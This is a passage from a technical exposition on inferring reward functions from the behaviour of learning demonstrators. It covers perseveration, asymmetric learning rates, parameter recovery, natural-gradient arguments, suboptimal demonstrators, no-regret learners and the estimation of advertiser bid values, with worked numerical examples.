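People and animals also tend to repeat their earlier choices, regardless of the outcome. Psychologists call this perseveration and usually model it with a choice trace C for each arm. After each round, the trace of the chosen arm moves a fraction τ of the way towards 1, and the other traces move the same fraction towards 0. The probability of choosing an arm is proportional to exp(βQ + φC), where φ is the strength of the habit.

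A habit can make the worse of two arms look better. Suppose A always gives a reward of 0.5 and B always gives 0.6, and the demonstrator has learned both values. Its β is 5, its φ is 3.4 and its τ is 0.01, so the traces mostly reflect the last few hundred rounds. B then breaks down, and for a long time the demonstrator can only play A. A's trace rises to nearly 1 and B's falls to nearly 0.

When B is working again, the values favour it by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, but the habit favours A by almost 3.4. The net advantage of 2.9 gives A about 95% of the pulls. Occasional pulls of B weaken the habit slightly, and the demonstrator settles at about 90% A. The traces are then 0.9 and 0.1, so the habit contributes 3.4 × 0.8 = 2.7, and the net advantage of 2.2 keeps the demonstrator choosing A 90% of the time. An observer who left out habit would infer from these choices that A's reward is 2.2/5 = 0.44 higher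 than B's, although it is actually 0.1 lower.

The observer could distinguish the two explanations, but only with a long record and only by looking at the order of the pulls as well as their frequency. With the habit, each pull of B makes another pull of B about 0.6 percentage points more likely in the next round, whereas without it, the choices of a demonstrator that has finished learning are independent.

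Experiments seem to show something similar. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* attributes people's pursuit of a hard-to-get avatar to a tendency to repeat earlier choices. In *A reinforcement learning model with choice traces for a progressive ratio schedule*, adding a choice trace to value learning best explained how mice pressed levers for rewards that required more and more presses.

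If φ is negative, the demonstrator prefers whatever it has chosen less often. With two arms, this makes the gap in reward look smaller but does not reverse the order in the long run. Suppose A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's and β is 5. The demonstrator picks A 73% of the time if φ is 0 and 60% of the time if φ is −3. An observer who saw the 60% and assumed φ was 0 would estimate the gap at 0.08.

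A bonus for information can distort the inferred rewards more, because it may apply to only one arm. If A gives a reward of 0.6 and B gives 0.4, a bonus of 0.3 for learning about B produces the same choices as if B gave 0.7. The bonus normally fades as the demonstrator learns about the arm, but it may last if the arm keeps changing. *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* compares a model whose weight on curiosity can change every round with plain value learning whose β can also change every round. Either model can fit the choices arbitrarily closely, so telling them apart is "essentially impossible". An observer can learn about these quantities from the data only by restricting how quickly they can change.

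### Learning more from good news

A learner may also have two learning rates, α₊ for payouts that are better than expected and α₋ for those that are worse. If α₊ is larger, its estimates settle above the true averages. For an arm that pays 1 with probability q and otherwise 0, the estimate settles around the point where the expected upward and downward steps cancel:

Q = α₊q / (α₊q + α₋(1 − q)).

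This always increases with q, so unequal learning rates do not change how the learner ranks arms that differ only in how often they pay. They can change the ranking if the arms also differ in risk. Suppose a safe arm always pays 0.5, and a risky arm pays 1 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise. The safe arm pays more on average. But if α₊ is 0.3 and α₋ is 0.1, the learner's estimate for the risky arm settles near 0.67, so it prefers that arm. An observer who assumed equal learning rates would conclude that the demonstrator values a payout of 1 more than three times as much as a payout of 0.5.

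### Recovering known parameters

In these experiments the researcher sets the payouts and records each one. An observer trying to infer rewards can't see how the payouts were set or what they were, so the observer's task is at least as hard as the researcher's. In the standard test, called parameter recovery, researchers simulate learners with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated choices and check whether they get the same parameters back.

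Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 value learners, each making 1,000 choices between an arm that paid 20% of the time and one that paid 80% of the time. Fitting recovered the learners' parameters fairly well when β was between about 1 and 10. Outside that range, both β and the learning rate were harder to recover, because choices at very low β are too random to show much of what a learner has learned, and learners with very high β all behave alike.

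Recovering the type of rule can be harder still. In another test, Wilson and Collins simulated five kinds of demonstrator, including a value learner, one driven only by habit, and a mixture of the two. When the simulated choices were fairly noisy, model comparison identified the mixture only 30% of the time. Raising every β by 1 made the rules much easier to tell apart.

A good fit can also suggest the wrong learning rule. Wilson and Collins describe a simulation by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in which a value learner chose between two arms that swapped payouts partway through. A model based only on habit predicted the learner's behavior better than win-stay, lose-shift did, because the learner often repeated its choices. But the habit model does not respond to reward, so when the researchers simulated it on the same task, it could not adapt to the swap. An observer who trusted the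 fit would have concluded that the learner was indifferent to payouts.

Noisy choices and extra processes make a learning rule's parameters harder to recover. In simulations from *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), when the true learning rate was above 0.5, the average estimate hardly changed with it and depended mostly on how noisy the choices were. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) tested mixtures of value learning and a tendency to repeat or avoid past choices. The noise and reward scale were known in advance, so the fit only had to find the learning rate, the weight of each process and whether the learner repeated or avoided its choices. It could still recover the learning rate and weights poorly when value learning had little weight.

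Results depend heavily on the task, and some are much better. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reports strong recovery for 200 simulated learners that made only 200 choices each, when the fitted model was the one that had generated the data. More data or a second kind of data also helps. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* estimates how much people plan ahead instead of repeating choices that were rewarded. The correlation between the true and recovered values was 0.61 with 200 choices and 0.97 with 5,000. Modelling reaction times as well raised it to 0.90 with 200 choices.

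The design of the task can also separate a bias from a reward. Wilson and Collins simulated learners that treated the left-hand arm as if its reward were slightly higher. This bias is in the same units as reward, so with one pair of arms in fixed positions it would be hard to distinguish from a better left-hand arm. In their simulation, the better arm was on the left in some blocks and on the right in others, while the bias stayed on the left. Fits recovered the learning rate and β well only when they included the bias.

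### Unequal learning rates or repetition?

The longest dispute over these substitutions concerns unequal learning rates. Several experiments had found that people learn more from outcomes that confirm their choices than from those that contradict them. People who learn this way will often stick with an arm despite bad results, but so will people who repeat their choices out of habit. In 2018 Kentaro Katahira showed that if researchers leave habit out of the model, learners with equal learning rates can seem to have unequal ones.

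*Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (Sugawara and Katahira, 2021) tested this on 143 people who chose between pairs of symbols online. When people saw only their chosen symbol's result, a model without habit gave a clearly higher learning rate for good news. The difference remained when the model included a tendency to repeat the previous choice, but vanished when it included a habit built up over many choices. The same happened when people saw both symbols' results. In an older dataset from a task with risky options, however, people learned more from bad news, and this difference remained after correcting for habit.

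*Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) then applied the correction to nine experiments with 363 people and 126,192 choices. The bias towards confirming outcomes shrank but remained significant in most experiments and in the pooled data.

The correction is imperfect. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, reanalysed ten experiments. They estimated each participant's habit on the assumption that learning rates were equal, simulated learners with those habits, and fitted the combined model meant to separate the two processes. The fits showed a false bias in nearly every experiment. Sugawara and Katahira had found no such problem in their simulations, but they had tested only one task design and a particular range of parameters.

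Part of the error came from the usual fitting method, which assumes that habits are probably weak. Dropping this assumption reduced the false bias but did not remove it. In a typical task, the bias disappeared only after about 7,000 choices without the assumption, and would have taken about 100,000 with it. Most of the experiments had about 200 to 400 choices.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compared the bias in each experiment with the false bias that habit alone would produce. Five of the ten experiments still showed a significant bias, or four if they measured it relative to the overall learning rate. The bias was also significant in the pooled data, so people probably learn more from confirming outcomes on average. This is little help to an observer with a single demonstrator, because the pooled result does not show how much of that person's repetition is habit. Vidal-Perez and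 colleagues say there is still no unbiased way to estimate unequal learning rates for individuals.

They also propose a task in which habit and unequal learning rates would have different effects. Two machines pay 2 on average and two pay 1, and within each pair one machine's payouts vary more. People first choose between a good machine and a bad one, and see both results. They then choose between the two good machines, and between the two bad ones, without seeing any results. Someone who learns more from confirming outcomes will overrate the more variable good machine and underrate the more variable bad one. A habit should produce no preference, since people will have chosen the two machines in each pair about equally often. Someone who likes risk will choose the more variable machine in both pairs. So far they have tested the task only in simulations.

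### When a reward parameter describes a habit

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets with 594 people in total. In six of them, participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture, and the number of pictures varied between two and six. With few pictures, people could hold the answers in working memory, and they avoided keys that had already been wrong. In four of the five datasets that included six pictures, people no longer seemed to avoid their earlier mistakes when they had six to learn.

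Collins modelled this as a mixture of fast, forgetful working memory and a slower process that follows the usual value-learning equation. She let the slow process value a wrong answer at something other than 0, and the best fit set that value to 1, the same as for a right answer. Collins takes this as a sign that the slow process is a habit, because when every outcome counts as 1, the learned value of a response depends only on how often the person has made it, not on how good it is. If we instead read the 1 as a reward, it would mean that people found being wrong just as rewarding as being right.

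In her simulations of a two-armed bandit, the habit alone performed at chance. When working memory steered some choices towards the better arm, the habit repeated them, and the combined behaviour resembled ordinary value learning.

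## Is it enough to assume that the demonstrator improves?

An observer often can't tell which learning rule a demonstrator follows, but may still be willing to assume that the demonstrator improves with practice, meaning that each change in its policy raises its expected reward. This seems to be about the weakest assumption that connects learning to reward, but it rules out two candidates that the impossibility theorem left possible, −R and zero reward. If expected reward rises along the path under R, it falls under −R and stays constant under zero reward. Many other rewards remain possible, and the best option may differ between them.

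### The steepest way up

A short list of numbers, such as a bandit learner's choice probabilities, can describe a policy. The expected reward J depends on these numbers. The gradient of J is the list of its partial derivatives, each of which is the rate at which J rises when one number increases and the others stay fixed. Gradient ascent changes the numbers in proportion to the gradient, which raises J more than any other small step of the same length.

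The answer depends on how one measures length. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, imagine a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map. If the map is sheared, the same method produces a different route, which still leads uphill. A mountain has true distances, but for the numbers inside a learner, it is often unclear which changes should count as equally large. For example, a synapse may need more energy to raise its probability of releasing a signal from 0.9 to 1.0 than from 0.5 to 0.6.

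Choosing a measure of length amounts to choosing a symmetric positive definite matrix. Such a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors by positive factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and never turns a vector by 90 degrees or more. The steepest direction is then the gradient multiplied by a matrix of this kind, and a learner that moves in this direction performs natural gradient ascent. (Some researchers reserve the name for one particular matrix from statistics.)

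With n parameters, the matrix has n(n + 1)/2 free entries, or 55 for ten parameters, and each entry may vary with the learner's position. Surace and colleagues conclude that unless something restricts the matrix, the claim that "the brain follows the gradient" predicts little about the brain's path, even when the objective is known. The observer has the reverse problem of inferring an unknown objective from the path.

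### Every improvement is a gradient step

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov proved in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (2024) that a suitable choice of the matrix can account for any improvement. Let y be the gradient of J and g the learner's update. A small update changes J by y·g, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, so it improves J exactly when y·g is positive, which means the angle between y and g is less than 90 degrees.

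To find the matrix, choose vectors v₁, …, vₙ₋₁ that span all the directions perpendicular to y, and let

P = ggᵀ/(y·g) + v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁ᵀ,

where ggᵀ is the matrix that turns any vector x into (g·x)g. Multiplying P by y gives g from the first term and nothing from the others, because each v is perpendicular to y. So Py = g.

P is symmetric, and for any vector x,

x·Px = (g·x)²/(y·g) + (v₁·x)² + … + (vₙ₋₁·x)².

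This is never negative. It is zero only if x is perpendicular to g and to every v. Only multiples of y are perpendicular to every v, and y itself is not perpendicular to g, so x must be zero. P is therefore positive definite, which completes the proof. (Shoji and colleagues construct the inverse matrix, with y and g in each other's places, and show that every suitable matrix has this form.)

For example, suppose the gradient is (1, 1) but the learner's update is (2, −1), which lowers the second parameter even though raising it would increase J. J still improves because y·g = 1, which is positive. With v₁ = (1, −1), the matrix P has rows (5, −3) and (−3, 2) and turns the gradient into the learner's update.

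This works even if the learner doesn't calculate a gradient. Shoji and colleagues computed the matrix for a small neural network that learned to classify handwritten digits by feedback alignment, which replaces part of the usual gradient calculation with fixed random weights.

### One inequality per step

Shoji and colleagues take the objective as given. What follows is a derivation from their theorem for an observer who doesn't know the objective.

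Let p be the list of a bandit learner's choice probabilities and r the list of average rewards. Expected reward is r·p, so a step from p to p′ raises it by exactly r·(p′ − p), however large the step. If this is positive at every step for some candidate reward r, the theorem supplies a matrix for each step, and a natural-gradient learner with that reward would follow the observed path exactly. If it is zero or negative at any step, no positive definite matrix can produce that step. The identified set therefore consists of every reward that satisfies

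r·(p′ − p) > 0

at every step. Each step supplies one linear inequality, which by itself excludes half of all rewards. The same description works with several states if p lists the discounted share of time that the demonstrator spends on each action in each state.

Although the matrix can change from step to step, a single rule that assigns one matrix to each policy can produce the whole path, because a path that improves at every step never returns to an earlier policy. Requiring the same matrix throughout would not help identify the reward. In a bandit, all steps would then point in the same direction, so each would give the observer the same inequality.

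A stronger assumption is that the learner would improve whatever the rewards were. *Improving the Speed of Response of Learning Algorithms Using Multiple Models* (Narendra, Mukhopadhyay and Wang, 2015) calls a rule absolutely expedient if its expected reward rises at every step in every environment. *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules* (Börgers, Morales and Sarin, 2004) identifies a wide variety of such rules, all related to the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory, in which an option's share grows when its reward is above average. *A note on absolutely expedient learning rules* (Oyarzun, 2014) characterises all of them by a matrix that determines the expected improvement.

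Assuming that the demonstrator improves doesn't help an observer who sees only one environment. Take any reward r in the identified set and a matrix P that produces the observed step from it. Suppose a learner pulls arm i, receives x, and changes the probability of each arm j by xPⱼᵢ/pᵢ. Averaged over its pulls, its step is Pr, the observed step. If the true rewards were instead r′, its expected reward would rise by r′·Pr′, which is positive unless all arms give the same reward. This assumes that P acts only on changes that keep the total probability at 1, every arm has some chance of being pulled, and the steps are small. So every reward in the identified set also fits a learner that improves in every environment.

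### Three steps to the second-best arm

For example, a learner might choose among three arms, A, B and C, picking each equally often at first and always picking B by the end. As it learns, its expected reward changes as shown in the table, which covers three reward functions.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Rewards 1, 0.6, 0 | Rewards 0, 1, 0 | Rewards 0, 0.75, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0.583 |
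| 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 | 0.570 | 0.450 | 0.588 |
| 0.20, 0.65, 0.15 | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.638 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.750 |

Expected reward rises at every step in all three columns, but the best arm is A in the first, B in the second and C in the third. Assuming only that the demonstrator improves is therefore not enough to identify even the best arm.

The inequalities do rule out B as the worst arm. By the last step, A can be the best only if B's lead over C is more than 4/3 of A's lead over B. By the first step, C can be the best only if B's lead over A is more than 2.5 times C's lead over B. The middle step adds nothing, because its inequality follows from the other two.

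Ordinary learners can also end up on the wrong arm. One example is a learner with an aspiration level of zero. When arms pay either 1 or 0, its rule is called linear reward-inaction, because a failure changes nothing. On average, its expected reward rises at each step by the learning speed times the variance of the arms' average payoffs under the current policy, so it improves in every environment where the arms differ. But Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) note in *Reinforcement Learning* that it always settles on a single arm, which is not always the best one. In a two-arm simulation by Narendra and colleagues, the rule took about 500 rounds to settle, and they warn that speeding it up makes it more likely to settle on the wrong arm.

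An observer could also assume that the learner ends at the best arm. In this example, the observer would then learn only that B is best. The shares of A and C only ever fall, so every reward that puts B first satisfies all three inequalities, and watching an expert would have been just as informative. The observer would learn more from the path if another arm's share rose along the way. For instance, if the learner had first moved to (0.40, 0.40, 0.20), the observer would know that the difference in reward between B and C is more than half the difference between B and A.

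### Limiting the matrix

Extreme rewards fit only with the help of extreme matrices. The condition number κ of a matrix is its largest stretching factor divided by its smallest. If κ is 1, the learner follows the ordinary gradient. Shoji and colleagues proved that if ψ is the angle between the gradient and the update, the smallest condition number that can account for it is (1 + sin ψ)/(1 − sin ψ). An observer who assumes that the condition number is at most κ can turn this around:

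sin ψ ≤ (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

For κ = 3, the right-hand side is 1/2, so the update can be at most 30 degrees from the gradient. A matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second alone reaches this limit. It maps (1, 1.73), which points 60 degrees above the horizontal, to (3, 1.73), which points 30 degrees above it.

With three arms, every reward is a direction on a circle if we ignore its additive constant and scale. Arm B is best for 120 of the circle's 360 degrees. The observed steps also have directions, and the first and last are about 19 degrees apart. A reward stays in the identified set if its direction is within the permitted angle of every step's direction.

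| Limit on κ | Largest angle ψ | Directions that still fit | Possible best arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5° | none | none |
| 3 | 30° | 41° | B |
| 10 | 55° | 91° | B |
| 100 | 79° | 139° | A, B or C |
| none | just under 90° | 161° | A, B or C |

Any limit on the condition number below about 20 makes B the best arm. The reward (1, 0.6, 0) would need a condition number of at least 31 for the first step, about 300 for the second and about 3,700 for the third. At κ = 3, the observer also learns that C's gap to B is between about 0.7 and 1.75 times A's, which they couldn't learn from an expert who always pulled B. No reward fits if the limit is below about 1.4, so the observer can use the record to rule out a very strict limit, but not to confirm a looser one.

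Even an ordinary learner can exceed a limit on κ of, say, 3. At equal probabilities, linear reward-inaction moves along the ordinary gradient on average, so its κ is 1. At probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, its κ is about 33, because the learner hardly ever pulls C and so adjusts C's probability very slowly. If we describe the same policy by the square roots of its probabilities, κ is 1 again. A limit on κ therefore means little until the observer has chosen how to measure changes in the policy.

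Surace and colleagues suggest looking for principles that would settle the choice, such as the energy cost of a change, or Weber's law, which would treat changes of the same relative size as equal. They also discuss data on synapses that are consistent with the ordinary gradient, but probably too sparse to rule out a matrix based on energy costs, even though the theory being tested specifies the objective. An observer who has to infer the objective as well is in a worse position. (If the observer knows the matrix, they can undo it and recover the reward from a single step, up to a constant and scale.)

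### Setbacks

Few learners improve in every round. Under linear reward-inaction, a lucky payout from the worse machine makes the learner more likely to choose it again. If the learner is equally likely to choose a machine that pays 80% of the time and one that pays 30%, the chance of this happening in a round is 15%. An observer who required improvement in every round would reject the true reward the first time this happened. Watching many runs from the same starting policy would average out the luck, but the observer usually has only one run.

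Shoji and colleagues allow for setbacks by requiring only that performance improve over any m consecutive steps, for some fixed m. Average performance over a moving window of m steps then improves at every step, and they apply their theorem to this average. They conjecture that any sequence of updates with an overall improvement fits the natural-gradient form for some objective and matrix, but they have not proved this for every case.

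The inequality now compares each policy with the one m steps later. Adding up m single-step inequalities gives the new one, so every reward that fitted before still fits, and others may too. The larger m is, the less the observer can learn from the policies in between. In the three-armed example, expected reward under (1, 0.55, 0) goes from 0.517 to 0.548 to 0.558 and then falls to 0.550. The strict assumption excludes this reward, but setting m to 2 allows it. If m is 3, the observer compares only the first and last policies and learns only that B is better than the average of A and C.

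### Demonstrators who fall short by a known amount

An improving learner is a little like a series of demonstrators, each better than the last. Researchers have studied what an observer can learn from several demonstrators of different skill, and their results depend on knowing how large the differences in skill are.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) use the example of a racing team that can watch amateurs as well as professionals. They assume that one driver is optimal and that the team knows an upper limit on how much worse each of the others does. If the optimal driver takes one action and a second driver takes another, losing at most 0.1 by it, the rewards of the two actions can differ by at most 0.1. Watching the optimal driver alone would show only which action is better. The second driver adds nothing by copying the optimal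 one, and helps most by behaving very differently while getting nearly as good results.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require an optimal demonstrator, but they still assume a known limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. Each demonstrator rules out the rewards under which it would exceed its limit, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of feasible rewards. In one experiment, the demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, and each knew how to use only one of them. Under the reward that Kim and colleagues inferred, the truly optimal route fell short of the best possible total by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all twenty. Under a standard method that fits a reward to everyone's behaviour at once, the shortfall only fell from 0.564 to 0.550. So demonstrators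 who all perform poorly can still reveal a good reward if they are good at different things.

This result is guaranteed only if the limits are correct and, for enough demonstrators, close to the true shortfall. Limits that are too tight can exclude the true reward, and loose ones exclude very little. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the inferred reward performs.

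An observer who assumes only that the demonstrator improves can rank its policies but can't tell how much better one is than another. Kim and colleagues give an example in which a correct ranking leads to the wrong rewards. The true rewards of three arms are 1, 0 and 0. One demonstrator always pulls the first arm, two pull the second almost every time and the first very occasionally, and a fourth always pulls the third. The observer learns, correctly, that each of the first three does better than the fourth. A common method that fits rewards to such comparisons assigns all the reward to the second arm, because two of the three comparisons favour demonstrators who mostly pull it.

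Knowing a limit on how far the final policy falls short of the best would also help with the learner that settled on B. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the observer knows that the shortfall is at most 0.1, that rules out the reward (1, 0.6, 0), under which B falls short by 0.4. The reward (1, 0.95, 0) still fits, so A could still be the best arm, but an observer who chose B on the learner's behalf would lose at most 0.1 per round.

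## What can be inferred if the learner is known only to have low regret?

A limit on regret caps how much reward the learner loses over the whole record. It allows setbacks, but it rules out a learner that permanently settles on an arm worth 0.6 when another is worth 1, because that learner loses another 0.4 in every round. Many standard algorithms keep regret low, so an observer can assume low regret without knowing which of them the learner follows. From actions alone, the observer can then find an arm about as good as the best one, but learns little about the others. In an auction, the observer can infer much more by using the rules to work out what other bids would have earned.

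### Guessing that the last action was best

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a learner that acts for T rounds and finds out the reward of each action it takes. Rewards are fixed numbers without noise, and they leave open how far the results carry over to noisy ones. The observer sees the actions but not the rewards, and guesses a reward function in every round. (They also show how to turn a method for guessing every round into one for guessing once at the end, and the reverse, with little loss.)

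The observer's error is measured in three ways. The first is the reward lost by taking the action that looks best under the observer's guess. The second is the difference between the Boltzmann choice probabilities that the guess and the true reward would produce. The third is the largest error in the guessed reward of any single action. The observer succeeds if the average error per round goes to zero as the record gets longer.

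| What the observer has to get right | No-regret learner | Learner approaching Boltzmann choice, β known |
|---|---|---|
| An action about as good as the best | Possible | Conjectured |
| The Boltzmann choice probabilities | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of every action | Impossible | Possible |

The one positive result for no-regret learners is that if the learner's average regret goes to zero, so does the observer's average error. To prove this, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner's regret after T rounds is at most f(T). In each round, the observer guesses that the learner's previous action is worth 1 and every other action 0. An observer who acts on this guess copies the learner one round late, so the observer's loss in round t equals the learner's loss in round t − 1. The first guess is arbitrary and adds at most 1 to the total error. The total error is therefore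 at most 1 + f(T), and dividing by T gives the result.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a similar limit for problems with several states, where the observer guesses that the learner's last action in each state was best. They say the same proof applies, but this is not obvious, because an action also affects which states come next.

An observer who has to name the best arm can pick the one the learner pulled most. The beginner at the three slot machines pulled A 90,750 times, B 9,000 times and C 250 times, with a regret of 1,050. Suppose the observer knows that the regret was at most 1,050 but doesn't know the average payouts. If A's average payout were more than 1,050/90,750, or about 0.012, below the best arm's, the pulls of A alone would push the regret above 1,050. So A's average payout is within 0.012 of the best arm's.

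### Why the other rewards stay hidden

The same calculation shows that B's gap from the best arm is at most 1,050/9,000, or about 0.12, close to the true gap of 0.1. For C the bound is 1,050/250 = 4.2, which is no restriction when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Under these limits, an arm that the learner pulls often can't be much worse than the best, but an arm that it rarely pulls may be just as good. A reward that values all arms equally therefore always fits, because it gives zero regret whatever the learner does. The assumption that the learner improves at every step excluded this reward, but the assumption of low regret doesn't. Low regret still excludes the negated reward, under which the beginner's 90,750 pulls of A would give very high regret.

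Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the rest of the reward can't be inferred, using the example of an agent that plays the first of three arms in every round. This agent has no regret if the first arm is worth 1 and the others 0, or if every arm is worth 1/3. It behaves identically in both cases, so the observer makes the same guesses. But the two rewards differ by 2/3 on the first arm, so the observer's errors in the two cases add up to at least 2/3 per round, and in one of the cases the average error is at least 1/3, however long the record. The two rewards also produce different Boltzmann probabilities, so the observer can't get those right in both cases either.

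The observer still can't determine the rewards by assuming that the learner would have low regret whatever the rewards were. This stronger assumption rules out an agent that always plays the same arm and has low regret only because it was lucky. When payouts have no noise, a learner can try each arm once and then stay with the best. With three arms, its total regret is at most 2, and it behaves exactly the same under rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 as under 1, 0.1 and 0. With noisy payouts, the explore-then-commit learner causes the same problem. Low regret limits how often a learner plays arms much worse than the best, but doesn't require it to play slightly worse arms more often.

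### Learners that keep making mistakes

The rest of the reward can be inferred if the learner never stops making mistakes in a known way. In the second model of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the learner estimates the reward of each action and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β. The estimates approach the true rewards in the sense that their total error over T rounds grows more slowly than T.

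This is not a no-regret learner, because at the three slot machines, with a β of 5, it would keep pulling B and C often enough to lose about 0.055 per round forever. Over 100,000 rounds, its regret would be roughly 5,500, about five times the beginner's.

The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and infers the gaps between rewards from these frequencies, as with a Boltzmann expert. The gaps determine the rewards only up to an additive constant, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues remove by fixing the sum of the rewards. The frequencies include early rounds in which the learner's estimates were wrong, but those rounds matter less as the record gets longer.

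The observer's error comes from chance in the learner's choices and from the learner's own mistakes about the rewards. If the learner's total error over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, in proportion to √(T log T), so its average error per round still goes to zero.

The guarantee is weak when the learner rarely takes some action, because both parts are divided by the probability of the rarest action. In the example with β = 5, after 100,000 rounds, it limits the error from chance only to about 0.24 with 95% confidence, though the typical error would be well below 0.01.

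As with an expert, a wrong value for a fixed β distorts only the scale of the inferred rewards. Assuming that β is fixed when it actually changes over time is a more serious mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that Boltzmann choice could describe exploration if β rose without limit as the learner gradually stopped trying inferior options. Suppose the learner already knows the rewards, and β is 2 for the first half of the record and 10 for the second. The combined choice frequencies are then about 60%, 33% and 7%, and an observer who assumes a fixed β would conclude that C's gap is 3.5 times B's instead of six times.

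The two conjectures are that an observer can keep the total error in the choice probabilities below a constant times β√(kT), where k is the number of actions, and that a similar limit holds with several states. Only the most demanding measure in the table is settled for these learners, but with one state that result already implies a version of the others. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses at most 2e in reward, and the choice probabilities must be close too. So for any given reward and β, the average error goes to zero by all three measures. How fast it does so remains open, since the conjectured limit doesn't get worse when one action is very rare.

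### Auctions with one unknown number

Someone watching a bandit learner doesn't know what rewards the other arms would have given, but a search engine that sells advertising often knows what would have happened if an advertiser had bid differently. Each search triggers an auction for the advertising spaces on the results page. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and higher bids generally win better positions. In the usual format, the generalized second-price auction, an advertiser pays the lowest bid per click that would have kept its position.

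*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) infers what a click is worth to an advertiser by assuming only that the advertiser has low regret. Economists usually assume an equilibrium, in which each advertiser's bid is the best response to the others' bids, but this poorly describes advertisers that are still learning how to bid. Low regret is a weaker assumption because an advertiser bidding optimally in an equilibrium also has no regret.

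Let v be the value of a click to the advertiser. If its bids bring P clicks a day and cost C, its reward is vP − C. The search engine records all the bids, so it can rerun past auctions with a different bid from this advertiser, holding the other bids fixed, and calculate the clicks and cost. The only unknown is v, and its scale is fixed because payments are in dollars, as long as the advertiser cares about value minus cost.

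Now compare the advertiser's actual bids with a fixed alternative b. Let ΔP(b) be the extra clicks per day that b would have brought and ΔC(b) the extra cost. Switching to b would have raised the advertiser's reward by vΔP(b) − ΔC(b). If its regret is at most ε per day, then for every b,

vΔP(b) − ΔC(b) ≤ ε.

The rationalizable set contains every pair (v, ε) that satisfies all these inequalities. It is the identified set for this problem, with the amount of regret treated as a second unknown. If b would have brought more clicks, dividing by ΔP(b) gives an upper limit on v:

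v ≤ (ΔC(b) + ε)/ΔP(b).

If b would have brought fewer clicks, dividing reverses the inequality and gives a lower limit of (cost saved − ε) / (clicks lost). The values that fit a given ε therefore form an interval, which widens as ε increases and may be empty if ε is too small.

For example, suppose an advertiser can choose among three bids.

| Bid | Clicks per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 | $5 |
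| $2 | 20 | $20 |
| $3 | 25 | $35 |

If the learner always bids $2 and has no regret, a click must be worth at least $1.50 to it, because bidding $1 would have saved $15 a day but lost ten clicks. A click must also be worth at most $3, because bidding $3 would have cost another $15 a day for five more clicks. If regret may be as high as $2 a day, a click could be worth anywhere from $1.30 to $3.40.

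If a fourth possible bid of $2.50 would have brought 23 clicks for $27, the three extra clicks would have cost $7. With no regret, the upper limit on the advertiser's value per click then falls from $3 to $2.33. The advertiser's behavior is the same, and the observer learns more only because the advertiser is known to have turned down one more alternative. Real bids can differ by a cent, so a steady bidder with no regret may reveal its value almost exactly.

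More data makes the limits more accurate but doesn't narrow an interval to a single value. Under mild conditions, Nekipelov and colleagues show that the error in the estimated set shrinks at least as fast as the cube root of (log N)/N, where N is the number of sampled auctions. This is nearly as fast as the error shrinks in a comparable method that assumes equilibrium.

### Choosing the value with the least regret

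The observer usually doesn't know ε, but can pick the value that minimizes the advertiser's regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a review of research on learning algorithms in markets, describes this as a reasonable way to choose one point from the set. However, it adds the assumption that the learner's regret was the lowest consistent with its record, which is often false.

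With the three original bids, suppose a click is worth $2.50. The advertiser bids $1, which is too low, for the first fifth of the days, and then bids $2. It averages 18 clicks a day at a cost of $17. Always bidding $2 would have brought two more clicks a day for an extra $3, so its true regret is 2 × $2.50 − $3 = $2 a day.

| Highest regret allowed, per day | Values that fit if it always bids $2 | Values that fit if it starts at $1 |
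|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.50 to $3.00 | $1.50 only |
| $1 | $1.40 to $3.20 | $1.38 to $2.00 |
| $2 | $1.30 to $3.40 | $1.25 to $2.50 |
| $3 | $1.20 to $3.60 | $1.13 to $3.00 |

The least-regret value is $1.50, at which the advertiser is indifferent between the two bids it used and has no regret. The observer would conclude, with apparent precision, that this slow learner is a perfect optimiser with a lower value. If the advertiser had started at $3, the least-regret value would be $3. In both cases the set includes the true value if the observer allows enough regret, but the early mistakes make the single estimate differ from it.

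Nekipelov and colleagues applied this kind of estimate to a week of data from nine advertisers' accounts on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, all in one industry. They chose accounts whose bids changed often, sometimes several times an hour, so the advertisers were probably using bidding software. In each account, about 30% of the listings had almost no regret at the estimated value. For the rest, regret was spread fairly evenly up to about 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, which they interpret as a sign of learning. Advertisers bid about 60% of their estimated values on average, and slightly less when their regret was higher. But nobody outside the companies knew the true values, so the data can't show whether the estimates were right.

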